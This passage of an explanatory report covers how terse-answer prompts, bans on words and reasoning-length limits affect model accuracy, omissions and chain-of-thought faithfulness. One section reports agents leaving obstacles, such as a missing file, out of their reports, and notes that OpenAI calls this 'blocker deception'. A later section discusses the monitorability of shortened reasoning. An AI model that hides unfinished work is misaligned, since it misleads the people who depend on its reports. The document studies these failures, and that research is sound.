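A model with no separate reasoning stage has to work through the problem in its answer. If it leaves out "16 − 7 = 9", it has to get straight from the question to the final answer of 18. A model that reasons first has already done the calculation before its visible answer starts, so it should be able to drop the explanation without losing accuracy.

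The results for GPT-5.4 partly fit this idea. Adeyemi and colleagues found that the model's billed output was 2.9 times as long as its visible text because it included hidden reasoning. Telegraphic style barely changed the billed output, and accuracy moved by no more than 1.2 points on any of the five sets. However, Sonnet 4.6 did just as well on GSM8K in telegraphic style without hidden reasoning. It could still write its steps in the answer, but in fewer words.

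The 15-token limit is more informative because it removes all the visible steps. On GSM8K, GPT-5.4 lost 28 points, compared with 34 for GPT-4o, 59 for Sonnet 4.6 and 82 for Haiku 4.5. Hidden reasoning may have made GPT-5.4's loss somewhat smaller. But GPT-5.4 should have lost almost nothing if that reasoning had been unaffected, so the instruction or the 20-token cap may have reduced it too.

A token cap can lower a reasoning model's accuracy by cutting it off before it answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small open reasoning model, the cap covered both reasoning and answer. At the shortest level, the model used up its 20 tokens before it reached an answer, and its accuracy fell below 1% on every set. The researchers left another reasoning model, Kimi K2.6, out of the main results because it returned no visible text on at least 99% of questions, even in telegraphic style with 300 tokens.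 A developer who wants short answers from a reasoning model should ask for them in the prompt and leave enough tokens for the reasoning.

None of these tests isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models with and without it also differ in other ways. A direct test would run one model with its reasoning on and off, each time with and without a terse prompt, on questions chosen without regard to whether models fail them.

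Terse messages could reduce accuracy in long sessions, because a model rereads its earlier messages and shorter ones leave it with fewer notes on what it has found. If the product also discards the hidden reasoning between turns, those notes may be all that remains. The coding tests are somewhat reassuring. Haiku 4.5 took about 40 turns per task with or without the caveman prompt, and the shorter commentary had no detectable effect on whether it solved the task.

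## Short answers and what they leave out

The accuracy tests in the previous section count an answer as correct if it matches a short, fixed solution. An answer that passes can still leave the reader believing something false. Honesty here therefore requires a model to avoid both stating falsehoods and misleading readers by leaving something out.

Suppose someone asks whether an 18-month-old router is still under warranty. An ordinary answer might be:

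> The warranty lasts two years, but only if you registered the router within 30 days of buying it.

A terse answer might be:

> Warranty lasts two years.

The terse answer is literally true, but someone who never registered the router will wrongly conclude that the warranty covers it. The omission doesn't affect someone who did register. Whether an omission misleads therefore depends on the reader, and the model often has no information about which kind it is answering.

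Every short answer leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. An omission matters when the missing information would change what the reader believes or does. This definition doesn't require intent to mislead, so it applies to models whether or not they have intentions.

### Questions that rest on a false premise

Brevity may also lead a model to assert falsehoods, especially when the question contains one. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 17 models. It is a set of safety tests in English, French and Spanish from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Some of its questions come from satirical websites and ironic forum posts. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. There was no such plan, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between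 the French and Italian governments.

The researchers gave each model either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for a brief answer, such as "Answer the question briefly". They used several wordings of each so that no single phrase could explain the result. Three other models, given a note explaining the satire, judged the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked a sample of the verdicts by hand.

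The request for brevity significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. In a related Phare test, models were up to 15% worse at rejecting false claims when the user sounded confident, so in the worst cases brevity did at least as much harm as a confident user.

The 20% figure is the largest drop, not the average, and it applies only to questions designed to mislead. If one in twenty of a user's questions rests on a false premise, even a 20-percentage-point drop would add one false answer per hundred questions.

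Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that this happens because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. To correct the question about French institutions, a model has to reject the premise, explain the mistake and supply the right information, whereas it can accept the premise by just writing "Italy".

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because "No such plan exists" would fit into almost any brief answer. A request for brevity may also make the name of a country look like the expected kind of reply. A prompt that asks for a brief answer but adds that the question may be mistaken could help separate these explanations. If models then corrected the premise in a few words, lack of space would not be the main problem.

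The result is compatible with the finding that strong models stay accurate on benchmarks when they answer briefly, since nearly all benchmark questions have a right answer and don't require the model to reject the question. The models tested in Phare all date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how often current models fail on false premises, but they are a good reason to test for it.

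### Banning a comma or the word "the"

Caveman prompts ban articles and pleasantries. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested similar bans one at a time and found that even trivial restrictions made models leave out content. They took 40 requests that call for several paragraphs, such as "Explain how vaccines work to protect against diseases," and added a restriction to each, such as a ban on commas, on lists or on the word "the". None of these restrictions limited the length of the answer.

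The answers still became much shorter, with GPT-4o mini's average falling from 472 words to 216. When GPT-4o compared restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, it rated the restricted ones 17 to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model. The seven models were all small or are now old, but greater size did not prevent the loss. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters lost more comprehensiveness than one with 8 billion.

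The ban on "the" comes closest to telegraphic style. It lowered comprehensiveness by 20% for Mistral-7B, 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 32% for GPT-4o mini and 51% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Qwen's explanation of vaccines shrank from 402 words to 55. The long version describes a vaccine's contents as weakened or inactive forms of the pathogen "(or parts of it)". The short version omits that parenthetical and mentions only "weakened or dead microorganisms", which is wrong for vaccines that contain just a piece of the microbe.

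Ten people with graduate education in science or engineering also compared the answers, without knowing which ones the model had written under a restriction. The table shows how much lower they rated the restricted answers.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of key points | −14.3% | −22.5% | −41.4% |
| Correctness | −6.0% | −11.2% | −21.8% |
| Helpfulness | −17.1% | −27.4% | −43.7% |
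| Conciseness | −5.5% | −14.7% | −27.3% |
| Readability | −8.5% | −15.1% | −31.5% |

The raters found the shorter answers less concise, possibly because their instructions defined a short answer with little content as "empty, not concise". A poor overall impression could also have lowered all five scores, including correctness. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people found the restricted answers less informative, but weaker evidence that those answers contained more errors.

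### Did half the facts disappear?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also measured how many facts the restricted answers kept. For eight of the requests and three small models, GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 factual claims in each unrestricted answer, then checked whether the restricted answer still contained them. On average, the restricted answers contained 49.8% of the claims.

The results for individual bans suggest that less than half the content was lost. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the original length that remained and the second is the share of the original claims.

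| Ban | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 93% / 59% | 106% / 59% | 69% / 56% |
| "The" | 49% / 60% | 52% / 53% | 15% / 29% |
| Commas | 52% / 55% | 39% / 50% | 11% / 34% |

When Mistral was told not to use lists, its answers were slightly longer than its ordinary ones but contained only 59% of the ordinary answers' claims. The researchers take the results for lists as a sign that answers can lose content without getting shorter. But the models chose their words partly at random, so two unrestricted answers to the same request would also differ. The study has no figure for how many claims two such answers share.

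If two unrestricted answers from the same model share about as many claims as remained under its ban on lists, then Llama lost no claims to the ban on "the", Mistral lost around six points, and Qwen lost about 27. This baseline is imperfect because a ban on lists may also remove some content, and eight requests is a very small sample. Comparing pairs of unrestricted answers would show how many claims they actually share.

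With commas banned, Qwen's answers were about a tenth as long but kept a third of the claims, so they conveyed roughly three times as much of the original content per word. This works well for someone who wants the gist, unless the missing two-thirds includes a condition that applies to them.

### Answers without "Certainly!"

Companies often add style instructions to a model's system prompt. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested four kinds on two of the small models. The table shows how much each changed comprehensiveness, again as judged by GPT-4o.

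| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Leave out openers such as "Certainly!" | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedge instead of making definite claims | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Use plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

The ban on openers applied only to the first few words and told the model to start with its first substantive sentence. Qwen's average answer nevertheless fell from 448 words to 113. The instruction to hedge also removed about a quarter of the comprehensiveness, so a developer can't assume that asking for more caution will only add words. (Some of the loss from plain language is intended, because the instruction rules out technical detail.)

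The researchers think chat training teaches models a small number of templates. In their view, an opener like "Certainly!" leads into a long, structured answer, and a model that can't start that way gives a short one instead. The best evidence is a comparison with base models, which have had no chat training. The judge preferred the base models' unrestricted answers only 45 to 59% of the time, compared with 78 to nearly 100% for the chat models.

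The researchers could also predict an answer's length from the model's internal activity before it began writing. This adds little support to their view that the model settles on a short answer in advance, because they mixed restricted and unrestricted requests in making these predictions. A predictor could do well just by detecting whether the request contained the extra sentence.

A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned to treat a request to skip the greeting and start with the substance as a request for a short answer, because the two sound alike. Either way, a missing opener probably affects the length of an answer more than the accuracy of its individual facts, since models fine-tuned on cold replies mostly stayed as accurate as the originals.

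### Answering first and rewriting afterwards

The models could write full answers under the bans if they worked in two steps. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three models answer ten requests freely and then rewrite the answers without commas or without the word "the". The table shows how much of the original length the rewrites kept.

| | Ban from the start | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
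| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

The models could therefore have supplied most of the missing material. In the vaccine example, Qwen's rewrite had 323 words and kept the original's seven numbered steps.

These figures measure length, not how many claims the answers kept. Unlike the one-step prompt, the rewriting prompt also told the model to keep the answer comprehensive. Adding that instruction to the one-step prompt might have restored some of the length without a second step.

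The rewrites avoided the loss mainly by staying long, which is little help to someone who wants terse output. The model could instead write a full answer and then condense it for the user, though the experiment didn't test this. The model could then choose what to keep from a complete draft, but it would write more tokens in total, so the user would save reading time but not money.

### Can models tell what is safe to cut?

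Brussee's caveman prompt tells the model to remove fluff and keep all the substance, which assumes the model can tell them apart. Alyosify and colleagues tested a related ability in small open models by asking them which of their own sentences were redundant. The models scored 0.495 on discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers supplied a perfect signal of what was useful, the model followed it without error, so its difficulty was recognising redundancy rather than acting on it.

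Only about 2 to 6% of sentences in the ordinary answers restated something the reader had already seen. The instruction "Be concise" shortened the same kind of answers by more than a third, so most of what it removed can't have been repetition. Some of it may have been greetings and other filler, but the shorter answers also covered less.

Alyosify and colleagues compared 23 kinds of shortening method, including prompts for concise answers, with simply cutting off the model's ordinary answer at the same length. None of the methods selected which content to keep better than the cutoff did, unless it had access to the right labels. The comparison measured how much of the original content survived, but a concise answer that ends properly is still easier to use than one that stops mid-sentence.

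The researchers next built a tool that deletes repetition from an answer as the model writes it:

1. The tool waits for the model to finish a sentence.
2. It looks for similar sentences that the reader has already seen.
3. A separate language model judges whether those sentences imply the new one.
4. If they do, the tool hides the new sentence from the reader.

The tool looked successful at first. On a small set of prompts that the researchers wrote, 35 of its 40 deletions removed only repetition, closing remarks or restated questions. For instance, it hid "Use a comfortable mattress and pillow" after the model had already recommended comfortable bedding and pillows. On 670 public prompts, the results still scored well on automatic measures.

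The researchers then read 936 of those deletions and judged that 59% harmed the answer. In a list of names, the tool hid "It is a unisex name" because the same sentence had appeared under a different name. When a user asked for the chemical symbol for sodium, the tool hid the sentence containing the answer, "Na", treating it as a repetition of the question.

These mistakes came from the deletion tool, so the 59% figure doesn't measure how often "Be concise" harms answers. The tool also removed less than 3% of the text. But the examples show why redundancy is hard to identify. A sentence can repeat an earlier one word for word and still give the reader new information.

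Requiring the separate model to be more certain before each deletion didn't help, as about 60% of the remaining deletions were harmful. The tool improved when the researchers restricted what it could compare. For example, they let it compare a sentence in a list only with others under the same item. On new prompts, 37 of the revised tool's 363 deletions (about 10%) were harmful.

The revised tool was still poor at protecting hedges. The researchers altered sentences so that they no longer meant the same as the earlier text. When they did this by changing a modal verb, such as "may" or "must", the tool would still have hidden 49% of the altered sentences.

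### Why automatic checks miss omissions

A second model judged about nine in ten of the harmful deletions to be recoverable from the remaining text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models that check medical notes.

Researchers built 500 pairs of notes from transcripts of medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single missing, added or altered fact. The judging models read the transcript and the note. Across eight ways of setting up the judge, discrimination between complete and flawed notes was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

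Fox and colleagues suggest that the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to check. Different wording and repeated votes didn't solve the problem. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two versions detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

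When a model gives a terse answer one overall score, that score may not reflect a missing condition, which affects how much weight to give the earlier tests of caveman output. Tessl's test is less prone to this problem because it checked answers against lists of required points.

People who write in shorthand have similar trouble with uncertainty. Fox and colleagues used models to compare 53 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. Another common type was an uncertain remark recorded as definite. In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a firm diagnosis. Not all of these discrepancies are mistakes, because a short medical note can properly leave out many facts.

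In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. Chatbot users are in a worse position to notice omissions because they usually have no transcript or complete answer to compare with the terse one. The person who asked about the warranty, for example, has no reason to suspect that registration matters.

### Obstacles missing from agents' reports

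Omissions also matter when a model reports on its own work. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps, is adding up a company's sales for January to March but can't find the file for March. It might finish with "Total: $48,000". That could be the correct sum of the two files it found, but a manager would assume it covered all three months.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as the earlier model on most other tests of whether they behaved as intended. These models are current, unlike the others in this section, so misleading omissions have not disappeared as models have improved.

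*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings on the omissions without giving brevity or anything else as the cause. OpenAI also advertises that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, but those tokens can include reasoning, code and commentary, so the saving needn't come from shorter final reports. All but extremely short reports also have room for a note such as "March file missing".

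The omissions could instead come from training that rewards models for appearing to finish a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests the company sees at least some failures to report obstacles as deception, not just a matter of style.

Researchers could test whether brevity contributes to omissions by giving the same agent tasks with planted obstacles, running each task with and without an instruction to be brief, and counting how many reports mention the obstacle. JetBrains and Cavaglione ran coding tasks in both conditions, but they graded the finished work, not whether the agent described it honestly.

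OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The models therefore had at least some of the missing information and included it when instructed to.

### When the caveman prompt allows full sentences

Under Brussee's caveman prompt, the model should drop the caveman style and write clearly for security warnings and irreversible actions. Before deleting a folder, for example, it might write "This will permanently delete the only copy of these photos" instead of "Delete folder?"

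This design is sensible because a misunderstanding in these situations can do serious harm, and such situations are rare enough that a few full sentences will hardly affect the bill. The exceptions are also specific, so a model can probably recognise them more reliably than it can tell substance from padding in general.

Exceptions for security and irreversible actions don't cover most of the problems in this section. The warranty question, the false premise about French institutions and the missing sales file involve neither. Even when the model returns to full sentences, it may still omit the fact that matters.

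A developer could extend the exceptions to cover mistaken questions, unfinished work, and conditions that change what the user should do. The first two would need only a short addition, such as "Say if question wrong. Say what you could not do." The Codex result suggests that such an instruction can help with unfinished work. Its effect on mistaken questions would need a separate test, ideally by repeating Phare's comparison on current models with and without the extra sentence.

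## Shortening the model's reasoning

Brussee designed the caveman prompt to shorten what the user reads without changing the hidden reasoning. Developers also pay for the reasoning, so they may want to shorten it to save money. This is riskier than trimming a finished answer, because the model may need the steps to get the answer right, and anyone checking how it reached the answer may need them too.

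### Why written steps help

Suppose a café buys 6 boxes of 24 cups. Eighteen cups break, and the staff pack the rest into bags of 9. How many bags do they fill?

| Style | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Full sentences | "Six boxes of 24 cups contain 6 × 24 = 144 cups. After 18 break, 144 − 18 = 126 cups remain. At nine cups per bag, that makes 126 ÷ 9 = 14 bags." |
| Notes | "6 × 24 = 144; 144 − 18 = 126; 126 ÷ 9 = 14" |
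| No steps | "14" |

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, and it uses the text it has already written to produce the next one. Once it has written "144", it only has to subtract 18. Without written steps, it has to do all three operations before it writes anything. A strong model can do that for this problem, but not for one that needs many more operations. The notes contain the same three results as the full sentences, so they should help almost as much.

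In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reasoning steps help just by giving the model more tokens to compute with. They replaced the steps with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so the model needed the content of the steps.

Some problems don't need step-by-step reasoning. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 could find the largest item in a list almost perfectly without it. On harder kinds of problem, its accuracy soon fell to the level of random guessing without reasoning, but was nearly perfect with it. The number of reasoning tokens it used on these harder problems grew in proportion to the size of the problem.

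### Four ways to shorten reasoning

| Method | What the developer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concise steps | Asks the model to keep each step short | The model skips a step it needed |
| Token budget | Gives the model a limit or a target length | The budget is too small for a hard problem, or the model ignores it |
| Cutting off | Stops the reasoning partway and asks for the answer | The model hasn't worked out the answer yet |
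| Length penalty | Trains the model with lower rewards for longer reasoning | The model learns to guess |

The first three leave the model unchanged, so a developer can drop them for a difficult question. A length penalty changes how the model reasons from then on.

### Asking for concise steps

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, with or without the instruction "Be concise" and a concise worked example. The concise prompt halved the length of the responses and made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But it made GPT-3.5, the weaker model, 27.69% less accurate on mathematics.

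Chain of Draft is a stricter version that asks for at most five words per step. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most tests, they also showed the models a few worked examples. The table shows Claude's results.

| Task | Accuracy: no steps | Accuracy: full steps | Accuracy: short steps | Tokens: full steps | Tokens: short steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
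| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 64.6% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 190 | 40 |
| Dates | 84.3% | 87.0% | 89.7% | 173 | 31 |
| Sports knowledge | 90.6% | 93.2% | 97.3% | 189 | 14 |
| Coin flips | 85.2% | 100% | 100% | 135 | 19 |
| GSM8K without examples | 61.9% | 90.4% | 65.5% | 249 | 74 |

According to the paper's abstract, Chain of Draft matches or surpasses ordinary reasoning with as little as 7.6% of the tokens. The 7.6% figure comes from the sports questions. On GSM8K, Claude's error rate about doubled, from 4.2% with ordinary reasoning to 8.6% with Chain of Draft.

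The last row is the most relevant to someone who adds the instruction to a prompt without examples. In that case, Claude was barely more accurate with short steps than with none. Shortening the steps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy less, from 94.8% to 84.4%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little reasoning of this kind in training. Even with examples, four small models lost 8 to 27 points on GSM8K.

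### How many tokens a question needs

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such prompts, covering 31 prompts, five models and three sets of mathematics problems. One prompt told the model not to use proper grammar. This resembles a caveman prompt applied to the reasoning, although a sample begins "lemme help u with this" and reads more like a text message. The table shows accuracy and average tokens on one of the harder sets.

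| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 80.8% (585) | 80.8% (324) | 74.4% (551) | 75.0% (506) |
| Be concise | 80.4% (415) | 78.2% (227) | 76.6% (442) | 74.8% (418) |
| Do not use proper grammar | 78.8% (189) | 76.8% (172) | 68.4% (217) | 61.0% (119) |
| Only give the final answer | 41.8% (9) | 48.2% (7) | 42.6% (20) | 32.4% (6) |

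Dropping grammar from the reasoning cut GPT-4o's token use by two thirds and lowered its score by two points, but it lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 14. Adeyemi and colleagues found that telegraphic answers also hurt a small model much more than the commercial ones.

When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, almost all the prompts fell on the same curve. Bullet points, bare equations and reasoning in Chinese were about as accurate as ordinary English of the same length. Dropping grammar therefore seems to do little harm in itself, though it may lead a weaker model to write too little.

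They explain the curve with a threshold they call token complexity. Model π answers question i correctly only if its response has at least a certain number of tokens:

$$\text{correct} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t \ge \tau_i^{\pi} \\ 0 & \text{if } t < \tau_i^{\pi} \end{cases}$$

Here, t is the length of the response and τ is the threshold. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens. With all but two of the 31 prompts, it answered correctly when its response was longer than that and incorrectly when it was shorter. Across all models and question sets, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90 to 97% of responses as right or wrong.

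That success rate is high partly because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the same results. A low threshold also automatically fits any question that a model gets right with nearly every prompt. The rule can't be exact either, since it implies that extra reasoning never reduces accuracy.

If GPT-4o used exactly the threshold number of tokens on each question it could solve, it would average only 121 tokens on this set, compared with 415 when told to be concise. But that would require knowing each threshold in advance. When the researchers had GPT-4o first estimate how many tokens a question needed, it did slightly worse and used more tokens than when it was told to drop grammar.

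### The price of a token in training

A length penalty tries to teach the model to write less by itself. During training, the model attempts many problems and receives a reward for each attempt. In the simplest version, the reward is

$$R = C - \lambda L$$

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty.

With λ = 0.001, a right answer that takes 400 tokens scores 0.6, and a wrong guess that takes 10 tokens scores −0.01. With λ = 0.01, the right answer scores −3 and the wrong guess scores −0.1, so guessing scores higher. Extra tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than λ times their number. At λ = 0.001, a hundred more tokens must raise that chance by more than ten percentage points.

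*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports what happened when researchers trained a small Llama model with λ = 0.005. Its average response on GSM8K shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the formula this was an improvement, because the average reward on these problems rose:

$$0.539 - 0.005 \times 78.4 = 0.147 \qquad 0.356 - 0.005 \times 29.4 = 0.209$$

The training increased the model's reward but made it worse at mathematics. With any λ below about 0.0037, the original model would have earned a higher reward than the trained one.

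A harsher penalty in *ExpThink* (2026) gave long correct answers the same zero reward as wrong ones. The model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers, and its accuracy on a hard mathematics competition fell to 7.92%.

Other methods do much better. The training in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) made small models' responses 1.8 to 4.2 times shorter with essentially no loss of accuracy. One of those models started at 5,890 tokens per response, so far more could be cut than from a model that started at 78.

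Developers can also adjust the penalty to the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the penalty on right answers by

$$s^{\gamma}$$

where s is the share of attempts that solve the problem and γ is a constant. If γ is 1, a problem that the model solves nine times in ten gets 90% of the penalty, while one that it solves once in ten gets only 10%. The model can therefore reason at length about hard problems at little cost.

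### Less effort in current models

Users of recent reasoning models can often choose an effort level, such as low, high or max, which works like a loose token budget. Choosing a lower level to save money can reduce accuracy. *Exstill* (2026) cites results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which averaged 67.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks at an effort setting of 25 and 76.3% at 100, where it used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

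Switching reasoning on can account for most of the accuracy gain. In *ReasonLab* (2026), doing so raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 12.74 points, but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.10. Making the token budget eight times larger then added at most 2.10 points in any of the four model families tested. The models had used only 7 to 20% of a medium budget, so raising the limit had little effect. Developers therefore need to work out the cost of reasoning from the tokens used rather than the limit.

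Larger problems need more reasoning. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems of increasing size. Accuracy at medium and high reasoning effort stayed nearly perfect up to size 1,024. At size 2,048, accuracy on the original wording was 64.5% at low effort, 85.0% at medium and 94.0% at high, while the average reasoning length grew from 3,623 tokens at low effort to 15,130 at high. Rewording the problems without changing their logic lowered accuracy at high effort to 65.0%, so the longer reasoning did not make the model reliable.

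More reasoning also helps less when the hard part is interpreting an image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved performance on visual perception far less than on text and symbolic tasks. If a model has miscounted the mugs, further reasoning may just build on the wrong number.

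### When longer reasoning does worse

A model's overall benchmark score can hide questions that it gets wrong only when it reasons more. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that a model called Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low effort. It solved 21 new questions but failed five that it had solved at low effort, missing all four attempts at each. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, each of the eight models tested failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest.

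Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built questions on which longer reasoning can make a model less accurate. One says that the model has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90% with longer reasoning. It kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on these questions.

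In another test, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their real grades largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues found no harm from long reasoning on standard arithmetic sets such as GSM8K, so the effect depends on the kind of question. The models tested are also more than a year old.

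Newer models can still do worse with more reasoning effort. *CaveBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the caveman prompt, tests physical reasoning from images. On the same 200 questions, high effort raised the accuracy of a model called Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

Long reasoning can also make a model less likely to recognise that a question has no answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models correctly recognised such questions 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, but only 62.1% of the time with the longest reasoning. Their accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Phare, by contrast, found that asking for a brief answer makes models worse at rejecting false premises. A model may do best with a little reasoning and enough room in its answer to explain that the question is faulty.

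### Cause or symptom?

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when models answered each question several times, the answers with the shortest reasoning were right more often than randomly chosen ones, and those with the longest reasoning were right less often. But long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the wrong answers. A model that has made a mistake may keep going because its results don't fit together. Cutting its reasoning short would then save tokens without correcting the mistake.

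The fruit question is better evidence that length does harm, because Gema and colleagues told Claude how much to reason and its accuracy still fell. When they set no length, models' accuracy often fell further. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but there was no such fall when they set the length. Much of that difference may come from the model writing more on questions it was already likely to get wrong.

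Stopping a model's reasoning at different points shows more directly what the later steps do. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports such a test on six models, in which 41% to 74% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. The measured peak may be partly due to chance, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged, so the clearest problem is wasted tokens.

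A program that stops the model early has to estimate where the peak is. *BLADE* (2026) describes one that saved 24.8% of Qwen3-8B's tokens and lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 75.2%. This result is well short of what perfect timing would achieve.

### Matching length to difficulty

Short reasoning can fail because the model stops before it has done the necessary work, and long reasoning can fail because the model talks itself out of a right answer. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose it needs 50 tokens for an easy question and 500 for a hard one, and every further 100 tokens carry a 2% chance that it abandons the right answer. These invented numbers give the following accuracy:

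| Length of reasoning | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 99% | 0% |
| 500 tokens | 91% | 100% |
| 2,000 tokens | 67% | 74% |

No single reasoning length is best for both easy and hard questions. A researcher who tested only easy questions would conclude that reasoning does harm, while one who compared 100 tokens with 500 on hard questions would conclude that it is essential. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that accuracy in real models rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that more capable models need shorter reasoning.

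"Difficulty" here means how many steps the model needs, which can differ from how hard the question looks. The fruit question, for example, looks complicated but needs only one addition. Difficulty doesn't explain every result. Extra effort had opposite effects on Sol and Gemini on the same image questions, perhaps because Gemini misread more of the images.

A low effort setting is sensible for looking up a fact or rewording a paragraph, but risky for a long calculation. Users who only want a terse answer don't need to lower it.

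### Testing whether the reasoning matters

Shorter reasoning could be just as accurate but less faithful, meaning that the chain of thought reflects less of what determined the answer. Shortening it might remove only padding, but it might also remove the real reason for the answer.

Researchers can't read a model's real reasons directly, so they change its written reasoning and see how the answer changes. In a 2023 truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. Applied to the café problem, the test would stop the reasoning after "6 × 24 = 144". If the model still answered 14, it didn't need the remaining steps, but if its answer changed, those steps probably contributed to the original answer.

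They tried this on a large model of the time with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could usually answer the science questions without reasoning, so the steps mostly justified an answer it would have given anyway. Larger models tended to produce less faithful reasoning, perhaps because they can do more of the work without writing it down.

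Cutting a justification that did not affect the answer does not make the answer less accurate. It may not hide the real reason for the answer, since the justification may never have included it. However, a test showing that the justification had no effect does not show that it is false. For example, a model can immediately answer that ice floats and then correctly explain why.

Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes one that corrupts individual steps and also examines the model's internal activity. In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025), researchers checked by hand whether reasoning that a program had stopped early still supported the answer, and concluded that it mostly did. But steps can logically support an answer even if they didn't lead the model to it.

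### Three kinds of length training

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, published the most detailed study of this question in October 2026. They trained three small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on competition mathematics with three methods:

- **Fixed limit** (ThinkPrune) cuts off every attempt at the same length, and an unfinished attempt earns nothing. Short attempts face no further pressure.
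- **Requested length** (L1) states a target in the prompt and lowers the reward for missing it in either direction.
- **Relative length** (GLP) compares several attempts at the same problem and gives a bonus to right answers that are shorter than the others. Wrong answers never earn a bonus.

To measure faithfulness, they asked whether the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, the model decides whether a patient has diabetes. Other language models see that decision and predict the model's decision about a similar patient, first without its reasoning and then with it. The score is

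$$F = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

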